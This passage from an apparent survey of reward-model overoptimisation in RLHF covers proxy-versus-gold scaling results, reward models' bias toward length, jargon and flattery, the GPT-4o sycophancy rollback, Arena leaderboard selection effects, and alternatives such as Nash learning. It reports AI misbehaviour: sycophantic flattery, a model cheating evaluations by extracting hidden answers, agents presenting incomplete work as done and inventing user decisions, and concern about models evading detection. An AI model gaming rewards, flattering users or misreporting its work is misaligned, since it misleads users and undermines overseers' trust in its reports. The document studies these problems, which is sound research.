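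The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, where it still predicted the gold score well. They are less sure of the other formula near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score started to fall later and fell less sharply. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons was no better than training once, whereas 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better result. Changing the policy's size had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both peaked at about the same distance.

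In these runs, the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of gold score on average, so the average gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the comparison data, where a pattern that used to indicate quality no longer does, as in the earlier example of the memo padded with docket numbers.

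### Newer models and larger datasets

Those experiments used GPT-3 series models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted a rule for how the result depends on the number of comparisons, since Gao and colleagues had found no clean one. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each to select from up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached for any number of candidates.

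For the smallest proxy, this peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons ($R^2 = 0.992$). But $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), the difference was not significant, and with noisy labels $\ln M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$. A straight line in $M$ fitted badly (0.571). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns diminish fast, but weaker evidence that they follow a square root. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, comparisons.

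Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed value with standard deviation $\sigma$. If each prompt makes a share $p$ of all responses relevant, then no policy within a KL budget $K$ can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

If this explanation is right, a developer with few comparisons gains nothing from a large KL budget, and the budget should grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. However, the model assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, the opposite of the smoothness assumed in learning-rate theorems. The experiment measured gains on new prompts and responses, so the proxies must have generalised, and the good fit therefore supports the formula more than the explanation.

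Creative writing gives a more mixed picture. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. They then trained smaller AI judges on its labels and used those judges to train policies. One policy, whose judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, reached a gold rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by the end of the run. (These are Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.)

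When the judge gave only a verdict, however, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting model raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. A developer who set a tight penalty for fear of overoptimisation would have missed most of the available gain.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall for direct preference optimisation and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Retraining on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before. Gao and colleagues' formula also implies diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the gold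 score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

### Longer answers

The curves show that proxies go wrong, but not what they reward instead, which is often length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with standard RLHF on three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to general questions; Stack, which uses votes on technical answers; and RLCD, which consists of automatically generated dialogues.

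"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" grouped responses into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. Any gain not found within the bands must have come from the policy producing longer responses. The paper also repeated the training with the reward model replaced by a simple formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length.

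| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF, tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is less precise than it looks because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

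The win rates come from AI models that imitate human annotators. These models may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers than training on the length reward did, but those answers won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. That would make length a crude but usable guide to quality in this setting.

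Raters on WebGPT had a mild preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues trace this to how the reward model learns. For most training pairs, it gave each answer close to an even chance of being preferred. The few pairs it predicted confidently were mostly ones where length predicted the label, and its confident errors were mainly on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter answer.

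Balancing the training data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack but not on RLCD. It also cut the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the original model had learned little besides length. On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced reward model gave shorter answers than the starting model, and its answers beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

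### Lists, jargon and flattery

Length tends to come with other features, such as detail and formatting, so correlations can't show which feature a reward model responds to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated individual features by rewriting answers, using 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then reversed the change in a second rewrite, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority view with the preferences of four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

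The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Across all pairs, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's.

A strong preference for a feature isn't necessarily a fault. The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did, and disagreed with people on only about 13% of pairs. They chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs, so they must have chosen it in different pairs. The chatbots preferred the flattering answer in 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

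The reward models' training data contained weak versions of these preferences. When only one response in a pair used jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. As with length, the models' preferences were much stronger than those in the labels.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated feature. The model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. It rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists. Training a model to penalise a feature helps when the model scored that feature too highly and does harm otherwise, so developers need human judgements on each feature before they correct for it.

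Neither study measured confident tone. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra attribute some of ChatGPT's habits, including hedging, self-doubt and verbosity, to overoptimisation. If they are right, a reward model can overrate caution as well as confidence.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, measures how often a reward model correctly ranks new pairs of responses, one better and one worse, to a fixed set of prompts. Bharadwaj and colleagues' extra training cut the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but the average RewardBench score hardly changed. A developer could not have told from that score whether the reward models had stronger biases before or after the extra training.

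Accuracy can also improve for reasons that have little to do with judging content. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Using the text alone, every model had a ROC-AUC below 0.74, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Adding the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt, none of which measures whether an answer is true, raised the best score to 0.84.

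Lambert and Calandra call the wider problem "objective mismatch". They borrow the term from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose its actions. In that setting, the most accurate predictor doesn't always lead to the best actions. In RLHF, developers measure how well the reward model agrees with held-out choices, how much reward the policy earns in training, and how well the finished model does in evaluations. They tend to assume that these three measures rise together. Lambert and Calandra argue that nobody has proved this, but they don't test it with an experiment of their own.

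Raychev and colleagues tested whether more accurate judges train better policies. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold model more often than verdict-only judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating. Its average lead over all eight was 126 points, enough to win about two comparisons in three. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version from the same training run with 82.3%.

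The gold model in this experiment was a verdict-only judge from the same family, so it may share preferences with the judges that did better. When a different and larger AI model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the result. High gold ratings also coincided with formulaic writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy opened with the same line.

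Held-out performance still has some value as a guide. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons held up equally well under optimisation, whether they reached that loss through size or data. Their proxies all had the same design and training method, whereas the two kinds of judge in the story-writing experiment differed in the form of their answers and how they learned. Accuracy may therefore be a fair way to compare reward models built the same way but a poor way to compare different kinds.

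### Policies that people prefer

Reward models improve policies as judged by people, even with modest data. In the InstructGPT paper, people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though some of that improvement came from training on example answers. Bansal and colleagues' selection experiment isolates the reward model's effect better, because the language model was unchanged and people still preferred the selected responses.

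This is compatible with overoptimisation, since the gold score rises before it falls and a developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the gain. But the developer can't find the peak from the proxy score alone, because that score keeps rising past it. In practice the developer has to ask people again, and Wen and colleagues found that human approval can rise without any gain in correctness.

### What a gold model leaves out

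A gold model is a stable utility function by construction, so overoptimisation in these experiments comes from errors in the proxy that the search finds, not from raters changing their minds.

The design also can't show what happens when raters lack information, because the gold model and the proxy receive the same text. If a legal answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, neither model has more access to the court records than the other. A gold model trained on the judgments of raters who trust citations would score the false citation at 0.7, as they would, and a perfect proxy would copy that score. The experiment would then show no overoptimisation, even while the policy filled its answers with invented cases.

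Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, which lies between the labels and what people actually intend. The riddle shows how easily this could go unnoticed. The search through 30,000 candidates ended with the answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "a sponge". Because the experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, it counts the pothole answer as the better one.

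The gap between proxy and gold may also understate the gap between a proxy and real people, because two reward models of similar design are likely to share some mistakes. A fairer test of hidden information would give the gold measure information that the proxy lacks. The programming task in Wen and colleagues' study comes close, since the reward used only two of each problem's tests and the measure of correctness used all of them.

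## Observations of deployed assistants and public rankings

Paid raters and gold models are substitutes for the people who use chatbots. Developers also collect preferences from users directly, through thumbs-up buttons and public votes. This evidence covers far more people than any experiment, but none of the cases has a control group, and developers keep most details of how they train their models private.

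### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at about 500 million.

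OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

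A new signal can do this even if the old one stays exactly as it was. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points more on thumbs-up clicks. If the clicks have a fifth of the total weight, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind. If they have two fifths, it is 0.2 points ahead, and training now favours flattery. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

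Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

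The A/B test was a weak check on this update because training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks raised one of the test's own measures. The others were side-by-side preferences and usage. The expert testers had a different standard, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in the feedback it collects.

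Several explanations fit these events. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound often can't tell whether the praise is deserved, which would be a case of hidden information. Other users may have recognised the flattery, enjoyed it once and then tired of it. OpenAI's statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback is consistent with both explanations. The people who click thumbs-up may also differ from those who complained after the release, in which case no one's preferences had to change.

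OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model that had every part of the update except the new signal from users' clicks. Its account is therefore good evidence that users' initial approval was a poor basis for the launch, but weaker evidence about how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy.

### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public ranking of chatbots also depends on users' approval. On Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score for each AI model instead of one for each response. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* explains that Arena multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1000 to get the published scores. If the fitted values are base-10 logarithms, this is the Elo scale, on which a model with a 17-point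 lead is expected to win about 52% of votes.

Voters choose their own questions and can take as long as they like. But the site doesn't show which answer is true, so a voter who asks about an unfamiliar court case knows no more than the hurried rater in the citation example.

In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that started the site, tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding four features to the regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. With $\beta$ for each AI model's score, $z$ for these differences and $\gamma$ for their estimated effects, the predicted chance of winning becomes

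$$P(\text{left model wins})=\sigma(\beta_{\text{left}}-\beta_{\text{right}}+\gamma\cdot z)$$

Each difference is relative to the total for the two answers, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger gap than 520 against 500. After rescaling, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting feature had a coefficient above 0.031. In the logistic formula, a one-unit lead in length would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%.

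Before the adjustment, five models in LMSYS's table shared sixth place. The adjustment spread them between fourth and eighteenth.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August test version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
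| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model stayed first under every adjustment, so style doesn't explain the whole ranking. When many models have similar scores, a small change in score can cause a large change in rank.

These figures don't show how much of the preference for long answers is a mistake. The study was observational, and LMSYS points out that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Removing the effect of length would then penalise models for good explanations. In earlier experiments, researchers could tell that reward models overrated length by comparing their scores with people's choices. Arena's votes are themselves people's choices, so judging them would take a separate measure of quality. The four features also don't include a confident tone, so a short, plain and false answer would keep any advantage it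 gained by sounding certain.

### Choosing which model to enter

Developers can improve their position by choosing which model to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best score, which is again best-of-n selection, applied to whole models instead of responses.

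Some of the gain from selection is luck. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and the highest of several estimates is probably too high. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from this noise. If a margin of 21 points is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average.

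The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are larger but inconsistent, at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

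New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of a model that suits Arena's voters. Arena argues that testing helps developers identify their best models, which is true as long as voters prefer better models. If voters prefer a model because its responses are long or charming, more votes will just measure that preference more precisely.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in a public ranking in April 2025, which puzzled users who found it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a possible reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version from the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". That explanation doesn't establish what feedback Meta used in training, so we can't count Maverick as a failure of RLHF.

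Singh and colleagues also tested how much developers could gain by training on Arena data. Raising that data's share of a training mixture from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on a benchmark called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure human votes. The experiment does show that a model can learn what one test rewards without improving much elsewhere. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and Arena's business depends on trust in its rankings.

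### The ranking in 2026

Arena now reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants privately, but Arena marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. If a developer wants a score published before release, it must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical to the tested one.

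New ways of collecting votes have brought new biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company that had supplied the earlier replies also had an advantage. Arena corrected its ranking by adding a term for each bias to its regression, but the votes still contain both biases, so anyone who trained a reward model on them would need a similar correction. In July, Arena also introduced rankings that use reward models based on its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*.

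That month Arena also began to rank models on factual accuracy. It labelled more than 2 million claims from real conversations and found that 87% of those in ordinary text chats were true. Responses in those chats contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, only about half of five-claim responses would be entirely true. Arena gives the factual labels a default weight of 25% alongside users' preferences, and expects this to keep inaccurate models from reaching the top. In effect, Arena is admitting that votes alone don't measure accuracy well enough, but it had to choose the weight itself because votes don't determine it.

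### Work that users don't see

Users don't see most of the work of an agent that edits files, runs commands and searches the web, so they are in the same position as the rater in the software-installation examples.

In one week in 2026, Arena recorded 128,244 agent sessions with an average of about 16 tool calls each, and coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code. If one of 16 calls has failed and the user opens two at random, the user has a one in eight chance of finding the failure. That chance falls as tasks get longer, unless the user checks more calls or the agent reports the failure.

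The ranking of agents that Arena launched in June 2026 counts a task as a "confirmed success" if the user's last click on it was approval, so this measure reflects only what the user has seen. Its original measures also include how quickly an agent recovers from a failed command and whether it calls a tool that doesn't exist. These two come from the session's log, so they don't depend on what the user saw. Arena also describes "bluffing", in which an agent presents incomplete work as complete when it could have disclosed the gap. Arena says this is rarer than simply leaving part of a request unfinished, but more consequential. In October it added a ranking that measures such deceptive completion, along with false attribution and unauthorised actions.

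Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* estimates how often coding agents mislead users about their work. The researchers had an AI judge compare what agents told users with the record of each session. They counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and had a second AI model challenge those verdicts. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 public coding sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. The two sets differ in users, tasks and models, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

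In one severe case, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool and got an empty reply every time. It then saved decisions the user had never made for other agents to follow. The user noticed because they had never received any questions, but an invented test result would have given them no such clue. *Agents of Chaos* describes similar cases from a two-week study with twenty AI researchers, in which agents reported finishing tasks although the state of the system contradicted their reports. Case studies can't show how often this happens.

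None of this evidence compares users' approval of an agent's work with a later inspection of the same work. Transluce's judge inspected sessions but didn't measure user satisfaction. Arena has both approval clicks and full logs, so it could have experts inspect a random sample of approved tasks and count the hidden failures. We know that agents sometimes misreport their work, but without such a study we don't know how often users reward them for it.

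Automated scoring offers an analogy. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts.

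| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. An automated scorer that checked only the final result would have counted the cheating as success, much as a user might approve an agent's work after reading only its summary.

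No human rater scored these tasks, and METR doesn't attribute the cheating to human feedback. It notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI to detect and report. If future models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. METR thinks ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

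## Tests of alternatives to one learned score

Most alternatives to a single learned score address one of three difficulties: choices that fit no stable ranking, facts that raters lack, and too few comparisons to cover the possible responses. Distributional reward models and models of raters' beliefs change what a system infers from the comparisons. Other proposals predict which response a rater will prefer without scoring either one, divide the judgement into named criteria, replace the rater with a test, or keep the score but limit how strongly the system optimizes for it.

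### Predicting winners without scores

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70% to 30%. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce any one of these results with a score gap of 0.85, but the three gaps must add up to zero around the cycle, so they can't all be 0.85. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Training with the KL penalty then leaves the policy unchanged. A model that starts out answering A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each will still do so after training, although raters would prefer C to its answers 64% of the time.

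Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts $\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. They then look for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

which does as well as possible against whichever rival policy is worst for it. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the rater picks the winner. In the 70% cycle, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. Against that mixture, A wins half the time when it meets itself, 70% when it meets B and 30% when it meets C, which averages 50%. The same is true of B and C, so no rival can win more than half the time.

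The equilibrium and a reward model can favour different responses when preferences form a lopsided cycle, such as one in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%.

| Response | Average win rate against the other two | Share in the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 29% |
| B | 40% | 14% |
| C | 45% | 57% |

Bradley–Terry ranks by average win rate, so it puts A first. The equilibrium gives C the largest share because C is the response that beats A.

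Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures respect the diversity of people's preferences. In their example, three types of people each care about only one pair of responses, and the three preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of the groups makes RLHF switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium barely moves. This comparison leaves out the KL penalty, which would make the RLHF policy change gradually too. The mixture also pleases each group only on average. An assistant that could find out which type of person it was talking to could avoid the response that person dislikes.

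### Self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that training one policy is enough to find an equilibrium. This avoids training two policies against each other, which is often unstable. The policy produces several responses, a rater or preference model compares them, and each response's reward is the share of the others that it beats.

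This reward is still one number per response, but it changes as the policy changes. When the policy answers A 80% of the time in the 70% cycle, the expected reward is 0.50 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C, so training makes C more common. Once C is common, B wins more often, and later A does. The policy may keep shifting among the three, but each response's average share over training approaches one third.

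Swamy and colleagues first compared self-play with training on a reward model using three simulated populations, each with a consistent ranking of three options. When they combined the populations in various proportions, self-play found the equilibrium almost exactly, while training on a reward model typically settled on a single option. In another test, they trained a simulated walking robot on cyclic preferences about where it should finish. Its finishing places moved in full circles over the course of training, so the average was right even though the robot tended to finish in particular places at any one time. Anyone deploying a chatbot would need a single policy that reproduces such an average.

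When a true reward determined the preferences, self-play learned at least as fast as the reward-model method on many of the control tasks. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, self-play did noticeably worse on some tasks, because a reward model averages out noise. This matters for human data because Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical rater is routinely inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. A method that can represent cycles may therefore cope worse with ordinary unreliability, though Swamy and colleagues did not test language models.

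Munos and colleagues tested an alternative to one learned score on summaries of Reddit posts. They treat training as a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred response, and they train the policy against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that a KL penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium and that, in a simplified setting, the final policy converges to it without averaging policies over training. A large language model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries.

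| Policy | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – |
| Trained against itself | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Trained against a blend, weight 0.125 on the starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Trained against a blend, weight 0.375 on the starting model | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Trained only against the starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The results depended more on the choice of opponent than on whether the method used a score or a game. Munos and colleagues don't claim that their method is better than RLHF, because the two methods relied on different learned models and the researchers didn't tune each one separately. Their full results contain a cycle in which RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat a policy averaged over training, and that policy beat RLHF. But each win rate was only about 51%, so the cycle could easily be noise.

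### A cheaper preference model

Comparing 64 responses with one another takes 2,016 separate judgements from a preference model that reads them in pairs. Such models can also change their verdict when the responses swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a short list of numbers and calculating the preference from two lists. In the simplest version, each response is an arrow with coordinates $(a,b)$, and the log-odds that it beats a response at $(a',b')$ are

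$$s=ab'-ba'$$

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so the predictions for the two orders always agree. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a-a'$, which is Bradley–Terry. When $b$ can vary, three arrows just under one unit long, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 70% cycle exactly. Longer lists of numbers add up the results from several such planes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four sets of cycles, where it predicted 100% of preferences correctly. Bradley–Terry predicted between 50% and 63% correctly, but no ranking can get more than two of the three comparisons in a simple cycle right. The researchers built the cycles themselves by switching criteria, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness, so the experiment shows that the model can represent cycles but not that people produce them. The sets also contained only 216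 to 363 instances, and the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs.

On RewardBench, the general preference model raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench doesn't test for cycles, so the gain may come from the more flexible output layer.

The researchers also used the model to train chatbots by two methods, and had GPT-4-turbo compare the chatbots' answers with its own. The table gives results after the last of three rounds, with Bradley–Terry first and the general preference model second. The length-controlled rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

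| Size of the learned model and training method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, earlier self-play method | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | 2,136 → 2,498 |
| 2 billion, the paper's method | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | 2,151 → 2,582 |
| 8 billion, earlier self-play method | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | 1,948 → 2,385 |
| 8 billion, the paper's method | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | 1,969 → 3,249 |

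Across all three rounds, using the general preference model gave a higher ordinary win rate in all 12 comparisons but a lower length-controlled win rate in 10. Much of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from a bias toward longer answers, which also affects ordinary reward models.

### How often cycles occur

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if no such cycle exists.

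Cycles may be rare in real majority preferences. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) examined people's rankings of types of sushi and found that majority preferences were transitive in every triple tested. But only 69% of the triples met a stronger condition, that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by more than either of those margins. Bradley–Terry requires this because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. Some of the failures may be sampling noise, but they suggest that Bradley–Terry gets the margins wrong more often than the order. Sushi is also much easier to judge than a legal memo, so these results may not carry over to long AI responses.

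The evidence on long answers concerns AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random choices would produce a cycle at least a quarter of the time. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), apparent cycles in a model's choices may come from several consistent orderings mixed together, as with the three raters. If human cycles have the same source, recording each rater's identity and purpose would be more useful than a model that can represent cyclic preferences.

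Another approach treats cycles as likely errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process in which people and AI models curate the labels together. When labels form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model, the process corrects them or gives them less weight. It reached 93% agreement on objective comparisons and 84% on subjective ones, against 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. The process probably removes many careless labels, but it would also remove a genuine cycle, because a reward model can't represent one.

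### An equilibrium of mistaken preferences

Preference models have an advantage over Bradley–Terry even when preferences contain no cycles. Munos and colleagues point out that an ideal preference model's prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other responses are in the dataset, whereas Bradley–Terry's ranking does. In the earlier example where 60% of raters hadn't checked the false citation, adding a clumsy version of the cautious answer moved the original cautious answer into first place in the Bradley–Terry ranking.

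Nash learning makes the outcome worse in this case. The confident answer beats each of the other two 60% of the time, so there is no cycle, and the equilibrium is to give that answer every time, despite its false citation.

Bradley–Terry did better only because the clumsy version happened to be in the data. The preference model represents the raters' choices more faithfully, but its equilibrium is a worse policy because most of those choices rest on a mistake. Changing the mathematical form of the learned model can't supply a fact the raters didn't have.

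### Named criteria

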